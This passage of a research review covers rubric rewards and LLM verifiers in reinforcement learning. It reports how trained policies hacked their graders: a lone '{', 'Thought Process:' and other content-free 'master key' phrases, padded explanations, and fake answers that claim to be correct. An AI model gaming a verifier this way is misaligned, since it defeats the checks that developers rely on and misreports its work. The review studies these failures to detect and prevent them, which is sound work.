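*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automated rubric writing for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. Several models each draft a rubric after reading the question and a sample response. A model merges the drafts, then compares two of the best available answers and adds criteria for what makes an excellent answer stand out. Medical and writing questions have an average of more than 30 criteria each.

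The last step is needed because once every attempt meets every criterion of an easy rubric, the rewards are all equal and give GRPO no training signal. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base using a weighted sum of yes-or-no marks as the reward. The model scored 60.9 on HealthBench with rubrics from a single model and none of the extra steps, and 66.2 with rubrics from the full process. When they rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, the same base model scored 62.1 after training, compared with 47.7 with the original rubrics.

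Adding negative criteria reduced the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria, and they trained with positive ones only. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that pitfall criteria made no difference. But a rubric with only positive criteria can't directly penalize dangerous advice, such as the advice in answer B of the worked example.

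### Rubrics distilled from expert judgments

Experts can also shape a rubric without writing one for every question. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard worked on a model that rewrites questions to help a search system find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria that apply to every question, with weights from 0.15 to 0.35. A judge scores each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, and the reward combines the weighted total with a measure of how well the search worked.

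A fixed rubric suits this task better than it suits medical advice, because every rewrite should meet the same few requirements, such as keeping the question's meaning and important names. The rubric also reduced the share of groups in which every attempt earned the same reward. With a reward of 1 or 0 for finding the answer, rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups. A graded search measure raised this to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to about 44%.

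More varied rewards alone didn't improve the policy. With unedited questions, the system found the answer among its top three documents 71.9% of the time. The graded search measure alone left this rate unchanged, while adding the rubric raised it to 74.0%. The researchers report an improvement of up to 6 points over the 1-or-0 reward, but that reward had made searches worse than leaving the questions unedited. The test used general-knowledge questions, so it doesn't establish that the method works in finance.

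### How well judges agree with experts

Overall agreement can make a judge look better than it is, because most answers meet most criteria. Ren compared five judges with physicians on 6,853 marks from HealthBench. The table shows three of those judges and an imaginary one that marks every criterion as met. Overall agreement covers only the cases where the physicians agreed with one another.

| Judge | Overall agreement | Met criteria marked met | Unmet criteria marked unmet |
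|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% |

Llama-4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement but gave credit for more than half of the unmet criteria. GPT-5 correctly rejected many more of the unmet criteria, but it also rejected about 30% of the met ones. The judge that Li and colleagues used in training, gpt-oss-120b, gave credit for about a third of the unmet criteria.

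Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to train medical models, tested Gemma-4-31B as a judge on 29,511 HealthBench marks. It measured agreement with macro F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.698 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another.

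*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar pattern in law and finance. For the paper, 182 professionals wrote questions and rubrics weighted from −10 to +10. Across 101 tasks, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.59). So a good judge can stand in for a second expert when marking a fixed set of answers, though not necessarily when a policy trains against that judge.

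Agreement also varies by criterion. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges and experts agreed 78–84% of the time on which of two answers better addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on which was more clearly executed. A research review in *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge matched human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The review recommends validating a judge on each criterion separately.

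Larger judges generally agree better with people, up to a point. On 940 criteria, Li and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.58 for a 7-billion-parameter judge and between 0.74 and 0.80 for judges with 30 billion or more. But judges with similar agreement didn't always provide equally useful rewards. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge scored 62.3 on HealthBench, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 66.2.

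The choice of judge can also change a test score by more than most training methods do. *MeditronFO* reports that gpt-oss-120b scores 53.0 on HealthBench with GPT-4.1 as the judge, 59.9 with Gemma-4-31B and 69.3 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Subtracting a constant can't correct for the differences between judges, because Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on specific criteria and stricter on general ones.

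### Rubric rewards in released models

Developers have used rubrics to train several released models, including Baichuan-M2, Rubicon-preview and DR-Tulu. These three scored between 50 and 59 on HealthBench in Li and colleagues' comparison.

Moonshot AI used a different form of rubric reward for Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's technical report, the model writes several responses to a prompt and then acts as a critic, comparing them in pairs. The critic uses core rubrics that describe how Moonshot wants its assistant to behave, others meant to prevent reward hacking, and some that staff wrote for particular kinds of instructions. Moonshot can make a criterion mandatory, but otherwise the critic decides how much each one matters rather than using a fixed weighted sum.

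Moonshot first trained the critic on examples of human preferences. During reinforcement learning, it kept training the critic on tasks with checkable answers, expecting this to also improve its judgment on tasks without such answers. The company credits the approach with improvements in creative writing and understanding what users want, but it doesn't report a comparison with a model trained without the rubric reward.

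## Accurate verifiers that fail during training

Researchers usually measure a verifier's accuracy by static evaluation, running it on a fixed set of answers without training a policy against it. A verifier can do well on such a test and still fail as a grader in training. The clearest case is in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, first released in 2025 as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. The researchers fine-tuned a small verifier, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. When they used it in training, the policy began earning reward after about 450 steps by answering with a single curly bracket.

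### Correct answers that programs reject

The researchers started with rule-based verifiers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four math datasets used for reinforcement learning and collected 8,000 answers from several models. GPT-4o labeled each answer as matching the reference or not. Two people checked 1,000 of these labels, including 200 on science questions, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

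One of the three programs tested, from the training library VERL, mostly compares strings. The other two, from the Qwen team and Hugging Face, can interpret mathematical notation. All three had a precision of about 99% or more in mathematics, so nearly every answer they accepted was correct. Recall was much lower, as the table shows for answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest model in the test.

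| Question set | VERL | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

In one rejected answer, the policy gave an angle as 45° and the reference was π/4. In another, the reference was the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, which the policy wrote out as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

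The Hugging Face program also had lower recall on answers from stronger models, accepting an average of 92% of the correct answers from two strong reasoning models. Stronger models solve harder questions, and the program misjudges answers to those more often. A program that works well at the start of a training run may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers as the policy improves.

A program's settings can matter as much as its design. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an audit that rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms. Four configurations of common programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In the same audit, one set of rules wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

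### Letting a model re-examine the rejections

Since the programs' acceptances were reliable and their rejections weren't, the researchers built a hybrid verifier. The program grades every answer first, and a model looks only at the ones it rejects:

reward = 1 if the program accepts the answer, otherwise the model's verdict

The model can recover some of the correct answers that the program missed:

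hybrid recall = program recall + (1 − program recall) × model recall on rejected answers

For the Hugging Face program and a small model on DeepScaleR questions, this comes to 0.935 + 0.065 × 0.50, or about 0.97. Precision fell from 0.995 to 0.986 because the model also accepted some wrong answers.

The small model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model that had not been trained as a verifier. It had a recall of only 0.77 when it graded all the DeepScaleR answers by itself, partly because small models can overthink simple comparisons. In the hybrid, the program settles most of the simple cases before they reach the model.

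The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Its average accuracy rose from 41.0% before training to 55.0% with the program alone and 57.3% with the hybrid. Training with the hybrid took about a quarter longer, but the program-only run didn't catch up when it ran longer.

General-Reasoner's 1.5-billion-parameter verifier also worked well as the model in the hybrid. The policy scored 57.0% after training on DeepScaleR and 60.6% after training on Skywork-OR1, compared with 58.7% on Skywork-OR1 with the program alone. The gap was wider on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, at 45.0% against 41.4%. General-Reasoner's own comparison found a difference of only 0.4 points in mathematics, but training stopped after 120 steps.

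### A better verifier that the policy learned to fool

The researchers next fine-tuned the small model. They had it judge answers to 1,000 DeepScaleR questions eight times each, kept the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's, and trained it on the roughly 20,000 that remained. On answers that the program had rejected, the model's average recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

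Training with the fine-tuned verifier looked normal until about step 450, when the reward jumped. To check whether the policy had really improved, the researchers had it answer 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, and GPT-4o graded the answers against the references. They called the average grade the oracle reward. With the program alone, or with the hybrid that used the untrained model, the training reward and the oracle reward stayed close together. With the fine-tuned verifier, the oracle reward fell steeply after the training reward jumped, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed.

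Most of the answers that caused the jump were either a single symbol or a long string of random characters. One question asked for 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, which is 0.3, and the policy answered "{". In its reasoning, the verifier wrote that this answer was the set {0.3} and that a set containing one number is equivalent to the number, then accepted it. The 0.3 had come from the reference answer, which the verifier was given. In another case, the verifier copied a string of gibberish into its reasoning and then labeled it equivalent to 2039191.

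The program in the hybrid couldn't prevent this. It correctly rejects "{", but the hybrid then sends the answer to the model, whose acceptance is final. A hybrid like this can stop a model from rejecting correct answers, but not from accepting wrong ones.

The best checkpoint from this run scored 55.6%, slightly above the program's 55.0%. The researchers reported each run at its peak, so this score doesn't show most of the damage. On Skywork-OR1, the two rewards diverged at about step 400, and the best checkpoint scored 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the program alone. On the science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy reached 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 36.4% it had scored before training.

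Without GPT-4o's grades, the rise in reward would have looked like progress. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proved that the training record alone can't expose such errors. In its small demonstration, a model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then checked a quarter of the accepted answers against the truth and used the errors they found to correct the updates. With this change, 95.2% of answers were correct.

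That correction relied on exact labels, which GPT-4o can't provide. People checked GPT-4o's labels only on ordinary answers, so their agreement with it doesn't establish that it handles strange ones well, and the "master key" study found that GPT-4o accepts some content-free answers too. In this case, though, it must have rejected most of the symbols and gibberish, because the oracle reward fell.

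### Thirteen kinds of fake answer

After seeing what the policy had done, the researchers tested other verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answers. These included single symbols, random strings of 1,000 characters, the word "Correct", hidden web-page comments, claims to have checked the answer, and instructions to return a positive verdict. They paired each of 471 DeepScaleR questions with one fake answer of each kind.

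The table compares the results with recall on the answers that the program had rejected and with what happened in training.

| Verifier | Recall on rejected answers | Fake answers accepted | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 1.5B model | 0.49 | 12.3% | No |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 0.62 | 18.8% | Yes |
| General-Reasoner's verifier | 0.86 | 7.7% | No |
| xVerify-3B | 0.78 | 0.4% | No |

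The exploited verifier accepted the most fake answers, so this test was a better warning than recall. But four verifiers are too few to establish how well it predicts failure, and it was less useful for predicting particular exploits. Fine-tuning raised the share of single symbols that the verifier accepted from 23.6% to 29.5% and lowered the share of random strings from 20.8% to 10.6%, but the policy used both kinds of answer.

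It isn't clear why no policy exploited the untrained model, which accepted almost a quarter of the single symbols. The researchers suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to find its weaknesses. The prompts may also have mattered. In the static tests, the untrained model's prompt told it to reject nonsense such as a random string. The fine-tuned model's prompt included the question instead, with no such instruction.

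Another possible explanation is that GRPO scores each answer relative to the policy's other answers to the same question, so a trick is reinforced, on average, only if the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the others. A symbol that the verifier accepts 24% of the time would be discouraged on questions the policy usually gets right, but reinforced on questions it almost always gets wrong. If this explanation is correct, a policy could still learn to exploit the untrained model on a harder set of questions.

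Larger judges generally accepted fewer fake answers, but size wasn't the only factor. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2%, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the version specialized for mathematics, accepted 12.0%. That is about twice the rate of the general Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The worst single result came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which accepted 77.9% of answers that merely claimed to be correct and gave a vague justification.

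### A verifier that gives no reasoning

xVerify, which accepted almost none of the fake answers, is a discriminative verifier, so it gives its verdict without written reasoning. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, developed it to score finished models on benchmarks, which also involves finding the final answer in a long response. They collected 191,600 answers that 19 models had given to questions from 24 benchmarks. GPT-4o labeled a selection of these twice, and people checked the difficult cases.

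Chen and colleagues added rewritten examples to the training data to help the verifier recognize the same answer in different forms. They replaced mathematical expressions with equivalent ones, relabeled multiple-choice options, and applied more than 1,000 variations to the sentence stating the final answer. The training set grew to 43,204 examples, which they used to fine-tune 14 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. All of the models had an accuracy above 95%, including on a test set drawn from seven benchmarks absent from the training data.

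The resulting verifier resisted empty answers and gibberish, though none of these additions was aimed at either. *From Accuracy to Robustness* put the 3-billion-parameter version into its hybrid and trained another policy on DeepScaleR. The training reward and the oracle reward differed by less than 0.004 at all seven reported checkpoints, the last at step 550. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 6.9% to 21.7%, at least as high as in any of the paper's other DeepScaleR runs.

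They suggest that written reasoning makes a verifier easier to fool. An answer such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct" can influence the reasoning and lead to the wrong verdict. The error with "{" fits this account, because the verifier's reasoning led it to accept a set that the policy had never written. They also suggest that training a model simply to classify answers as correct or incorrect teaches it to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

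ByteDance had reported the opposite for its own graders but gave no measurement. The xVerify run provides one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. xVerify-3B was twice the size of the fine-tuned verifier and was trained on a much more varied set of answers, and either difference could have made it more robust. The run also ended only about 100 steps after the point where the fine-tuned verifier had failed.

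### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

Two separate teams have published benchmarks for verifiers under the name VerifyBench. Both test whether a verifier's verdicts match labels from human annotators.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests verifiers on 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. Each question has one correct and one incorrect answer, chosen from the output of 22 models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest accuracy, at 95.9%, just ahead of Qwen3-32B at 95.8%. The Hugging Face program scored 67.0%, partly because half of the questions were multiple choice or had answers in words. The judges were much less accurate without reference answers, with Qwen3-32B dropping to 78.9%.

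The same team built a harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, from 1,000 answers on which five strong judges split three to two. On this benchmark, gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained for verification, tied for first at 87.9%. A verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%, since 709 of the answers are wrong. GPT-4o, the oracle in the training experiments, scored 72.6%.

The other benchmark, *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), contains 3,989 university- or competition-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, all answered by one model, QwQ-32B. When verifiers could read the full response, the best results were 91.1% for Qwen3-14B, which reasoned before its verdict, and 91.0% for the 9-billion-parameter version of xVerify, which didn't.

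This benchmark also includes the fine-tuned verifier that the policy had learned to exploit. When given the full response and allowed to reason, that verifier scored 81.9%, compared with 79.0% for General-Reasoner's verifier. When verifiers were given only the final answer, Li and colleagues listed the exploited verifier among the most accurate and reported a recall of 94.0%. A developer choosing between these two small verifiers by score could easily have picked the one that failed in training.

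Neither benchmark contains answers from a policy trained to get high scores from the verifiers being tested. Some of the models that supplied answers had been trained with reinforcement learning, but they had no opportunity to learn these verifiers' weaknesses. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't address reward hacking.

There is evidence that a verifier's benchmark score matters for training. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained with five verifiers that scored from 61% to 95%, the higher-scoring ones gave better results in mathematics, and the weaker ones sometimes left the policy worse than before. But a benchmark is less useful for separating verifiers with similar scores. Only the hybrid with the fine-tuned model failed in training, although its precision and recall on DeepScaleR answers (0.983 and 0.973) were close to those of the hybrid with the untrained model (0.986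 and 0.968).

### Why a fixed test set misses these failures

A verifier's false positive rate is an average over a particular set of wrong answers. If the policy starts writing different wrong answers, the rate changes, even though the verifier is the same.

Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of ordinary wrong answers and 30% of answers that consist of a single bracket, and one wrong answer in 10,000 is a single bracket. Its false positive rate is about 1.003%, so the brackets barely affect it. If training increases the share of single brackets to half of all wrong answers, the rate rises to 15.5%.

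A test set with 1,000 wrong answers, like that of Yan and colleagues, would have about a one-in-ten chance of containing even one such bracket. By contrast, the DeepScaleR runs sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 questions per step, or about 3.7 million answers by step 450. If roughly half were wrong, the policy would have written about 180 lone brackets by chance. Each time the verifier accepts one, the policy becomes more likely to write another.

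Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this process in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems whose correct answers they could calculate. They added specific errors to a perfect verifier and tracked its false positive rate during training. In one experiment, the verifier also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. The policy learned to get close, and by about step 50 the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer it gave. Because nearly every attempt then earned reward, the policy had little left to learn from, and its accuracy stalled.

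A more accurate version of the verifier accepted near misses only on one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the policy trained with it ended up worse, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Ranking the two verifiers by their initial error rates would have favored the one that produced the worse policy.

The result also depended on what the policy had to do to earn an undeserved reward. When the verifier accepted any response containing "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of mostly sound working, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the policy wrote imitation code with an invented output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey.

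Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a pattern appears at the start of training and how well responses containing it score under correct grading. Training collapsed when common patterns accompanied bad answers, while rare patterns usually faded before they could do harm. That may be another reason the untrained verifier held up, though the fine-tuned one's failure shows that a policy can sometimes find an exploit hundreds of steps into a run.

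False negatives were much less harmful in these experiments. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo filled its responses with repeated words that confused the language detector. But a policy can't always get around low recall. If a program doesn't recognize the correct answer to a question in any form the policy is likely to write, the policy learns nothing from that question. This may be why the program-only runs on DeepScaleR never caught up with the hybrid.

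After reviewing the field, Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers. They suspect that these rates understate the problem, but found no study that directly measured how often policies produce exploitable false positives during training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, likewise explains that training a policy changes the data its verifier receives, so the calibration measured at release no longer holds.

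### Testing for what a policy might learn to do

A test done before training can still be useful if it includes the kinds of answers a policy might move toward. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried such a test using rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. The policy had to explain which features of a situation, such as the user's role or the tool requested, determined the decision. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could identify those features exactly and score every explanation correctly.

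The researchers built several flawed verifiers and tested them on explanations of known quality, including some padded with irrelevant features. They measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average.

One verifier checked only whether the listed features were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation could pass by listing nearly every feature. This verifier ranked the worse explanation higher in 20.8% of comparisons, and its scores were too high. As the researchers predicted, a policy with 4 billion parameters exploited it by padding its explanations. The verifier's score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training listed eight features when only three mattered.

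A verifier that checked only the decision did no better than chance at choosing between explanations. The policy almost always got the decision right, so its attempts received equal rewards and it learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. A language model judge ranked explanations well enough that using it for training did no harm.

The researchers could easily anticipate the padding exploit because they knew exactly what the verifier ignored. Exploits are harder to anticipate when a judge can misread an answer in countless ways, and few people would have thought to test whether a verifier would read "{" as the set {0.3}. The test also predicted the kind of failure better than its severity. The sufficiency check reduced the true score in all ten replication runs, but by varying amounts, and Arunkumar and colleagues failed in five attempts to explain the variation.

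## Answers with no content that judges accept

Some successful exploits contain no attempt at an answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding one by accident when a training run failed, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*.

One training run used Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, part of the WebInstruct collection. The policy made four attempts at each question, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded them against the reference answers. During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

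The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94.26% of cases, the entire response was "Thought Process:". Another 3% read "Let's solve this problem step by step." Most of the rest were variations, such as "To solve this problem, I'll follow these steps:" with no steps after it. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct. If they had used the same judge for their final test, as Su and colleagues did, they would have measured about 90% accuracy for a model that had stopped answering questions.

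The policy probably needed little exploration to find this trick. Many ordinary solutions begin with a line like "Thought process:", so it only had to stop after the first line.

A policy's responses can become very short even when it hasn't fooled its judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a coding model whose output shrank to about four tokens because it almost never solved its tasks. Nearly every group of attempts earned zero reward, so the model had almost nothing to learn from, and within 30 steps its output had lost nearly all its randomness. The reward distinguishes this failure from a fooled judge, since it stayed near zero for the coding model but was high for "Thought Process:".

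Chance also affects whether a run collapses. Gupta and Joshi report a later experiment with ten runs of the same training on MATH, each with a different random seed. Five collapsed, mostly to empty outputs, which took over within about 170 steps.

### Ten phrases, five datasets

To find out how common the problem was, Zhao and colleagues tested other judges with ten content-free answers, which they called "master keys". Four were a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and counterparts of "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

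The researchers submitted each of the ten phrases as the answer to 18,252 questions from five datasets. Multi-subject RLVR contains exam questions from Su and colleagues' university collection, and NaturalReasoning contains open-ended questions from many fields. The other three, GSM8K, MATH and AIME (1983 to 2024), contain math problems. None of the phrases answers any question, so every acceptance is a false positive and nobody has to label the results.

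The table shows the percentage of content-free answers that each judge accepted, averaged over the ten phrases. The overall figure weights the five datasets equally. The last column gives the highest rate for any one phrase on any one dataset.

| Judge | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Overall | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
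| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Reasoner's verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
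| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Su and colleagues' 7B verifier | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

The general-purpose judges had instructions to output NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, but Llama-3-70B still accepted a blank space as the answer to 95.1% of the AIME problems.

A judge's average acceptance rate across phrases can hide a serious weakness, because a policy needs only one phrase that works. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a comma 0.3% of the time, a colon 24.4% and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6%. Testing only the comma would have made the judge look safe. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted hardly any of the phrases on exam questions, but it accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems.

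Of all the judges, General-Reasoner's verifier varies the most from one empty answer to another. On AIME problems, it accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1%. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, it accepted 7.7% of the researchers' fake answers, which included symbols and gibberish. No policy exploited the verifier in that paper, though one that happened to try "Thought process:" might have.

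A developer can't solve the problem by blocking the ten phrases. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short sentences and single words for text similar in meaning to the three English phrases, and tested six of the closest matches on GPT-4o. On GSM8K questions, GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." 50.0% of the time, "Solution:" 36.6% of the time, and "mental process" 16.1% of the time.

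All of these judges date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) found the same weakness in six openly available judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. There is less evidence about closed models. Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers research up to September 2026, still quotes the 2025 rates for GPT-4o and o1. Those rates may well be too high for the closed models now in use.

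### When a false acceptance takes over

A judge's weakness harms training only if exploiting it pays better than trying to answer. The average reward for a real attempt is:

reward for trying = p × r + (1 − p) × e

Here p is the share of attempts that are right, r is the judge's recall, and e is its false positive rate on ordinary wrong answers. The average reward for a content-free phrase is f, the share of questions on which the judge accepts it.

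Suppose the policy's attempts are right 40% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Attempting the problem gives an average reward of 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.41. If the judge accepts the phrase 67% of the time, about the average for Qwen2.5-72B, answering with the phrase gives 0.67, so the policy gets more reward by not attempting the problem.

Setting the two rewards equal gives the accuracy at which trying starts to pay better:

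break-even accuracy = (f − e) / (r − e)

In this example, the break-even accuracy is 0.62 / 0.90, or about 69%. With GPT-4o's average acceptance rate of 14.6%, and the same recall and false positive rate, it drops to about 11%. So a phrase that GPT-4o usually rejects could still earn more reward than a real attempt on questions that the policy almost never gets right. If the judge accepts the phrase less than 5% of the time, the phrase earns less reward than even attempts that are always wrong.

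Under GRPO, the phrase can spread from a single success. Suppose it appears in one answer in a group of eight, and the judge accepts only that answer. That answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, while each of the seven real attempts gets about −0.38.

Once the phrase is common, it is hard to train away. Suppose seven of the eight answers are now the phrase, and the judge accepts it on this question. If the one real attempt is wrong and the judge rejects it, its advantage is −2.65. If it is right and the judge accepts it, all eight answers have the same reward, so its advantage is zero. A real attempt can therefore get a positive advantage only on questions where the judge rejects the phrase. If the policy is equally accurate on both kinds of question, the rates above give the lone attempt an average advantage of about −0.69.

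If the policy eventually writes only the phrase, all the answers in a group are identical. A judge that gives identical answers the same verdict then produces no learning signal, even on questions where it rejects the phrase.

Zhao and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older algorithm, with normalized rewards, so these figures don't describe their run exactly. But REINFORCE also makes responses that earn above-average rewards more likely, so the comparison between trying and giving up still applies.

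The run penalized KL divergence from the starting model with a coefficient of 0.01. Suppose the starting model would write the bare phrase once in 10,000 responses. A policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of ln(10,000), or about 9.2, from the starting model. The penalty is then about 0.09, much less than the 0.26 the policy gains by writing the phrase instead of trying to answer. At that frequency, the phrase would turn up by chance about 12 times in the run's 120,000 responses.

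The break-even point can move during training because the policy's accuracy changes. Egashira and colleagues showed this effect in arithmetic experiments where the policy started with an accuracy of about 20% and reached about 90% with a correct verifier. When the verifier accepted every response containing "python", training collapsed. When it accepted wrong responses containing the word 80% of the time, training progressed much more slowly but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word, and training went almost as well as with a correct verifier.

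At the start, using the word gave the policy a 50% chance of reward, which was better than the 20% it earned by trying to answer. The policy probably became good at arithmetic before it learned to use the word. One of the runs at 80% fits this explanation, since it headed toward collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps.

Egashira and colleagues also tried many three-word triggers, and two of them show how much a trigger's frequency before training matters. Responses containing "reason step by" and "let me verify" scored about equally badly under correct grading. The first phrase appeared in 12.8% of responses before training, and rewarding it reduced the policy's accuracy to 2%. The second appeared in 5.9%, and the policy still reached 89% accuracy. A trick has more time to spread when accuracy rises slowly at first, so content-free phrases may be most dangerous on subjects where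 the policy improves slowly.

### Whether judges solve the question themselves

A model able to grade complicated answers may accept a colon because it checks its own answer instead of the policy's. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4, when told to compare the response with the reference, sometimes solved the question itself and compared the reference with its own solution. If the reference answer to a sum is 18, a judge that does this works out 18, sees that the two match and outputs YES, whatever the policy wrote.

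They suggest that other large judges may do the same, although they rarely saw it happen. They present this as a hypothesis, but *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an overview of attacks on judges, calls it the root cause. The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest content-free answers. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smallest model rejects anything that doesn't literally match the reference, while the next sizes up accept anything vaguely similar. They also suggest that the middle sizes compare answers properly and the largest solve the question themselves.

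This account fits the curve, but it takes four mechanisms to do so, and the researchers left testing them to future work. The smallest model's low rate also means little, because it barely agreed with people on ordinary answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.10). In the Llama 3 family, size made little difference. The 8-billion-parameter model accepted 76.9% of the phrases, and the 70-billion-parameter model accepted 80.6%.

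Some judges also accepted the phrases on far more questions than they could have solved. Llama-3-8B accepted them on 82.0% of AIME problems, most of which are much too hard for a model of its size. Su and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B could answer only 22.6% of their university questions, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 67.0% of the test questions from the same collection. If its success rate on the test questions is similar, it could solve at most about a third of the questions on which it accepted the phrase.

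A weaker version of the hypothesis is that the judge only checks whether the reference looks like a good answer to the question. This takes much less ability than solving the question, and the verdict still doesn't depend on the policy's response.

Either version predicts that a judge will accept fewer content-free answers if the question is removed from its prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving judges only the response and the reference. The table gives the percentage of content-free answers accepted.

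| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
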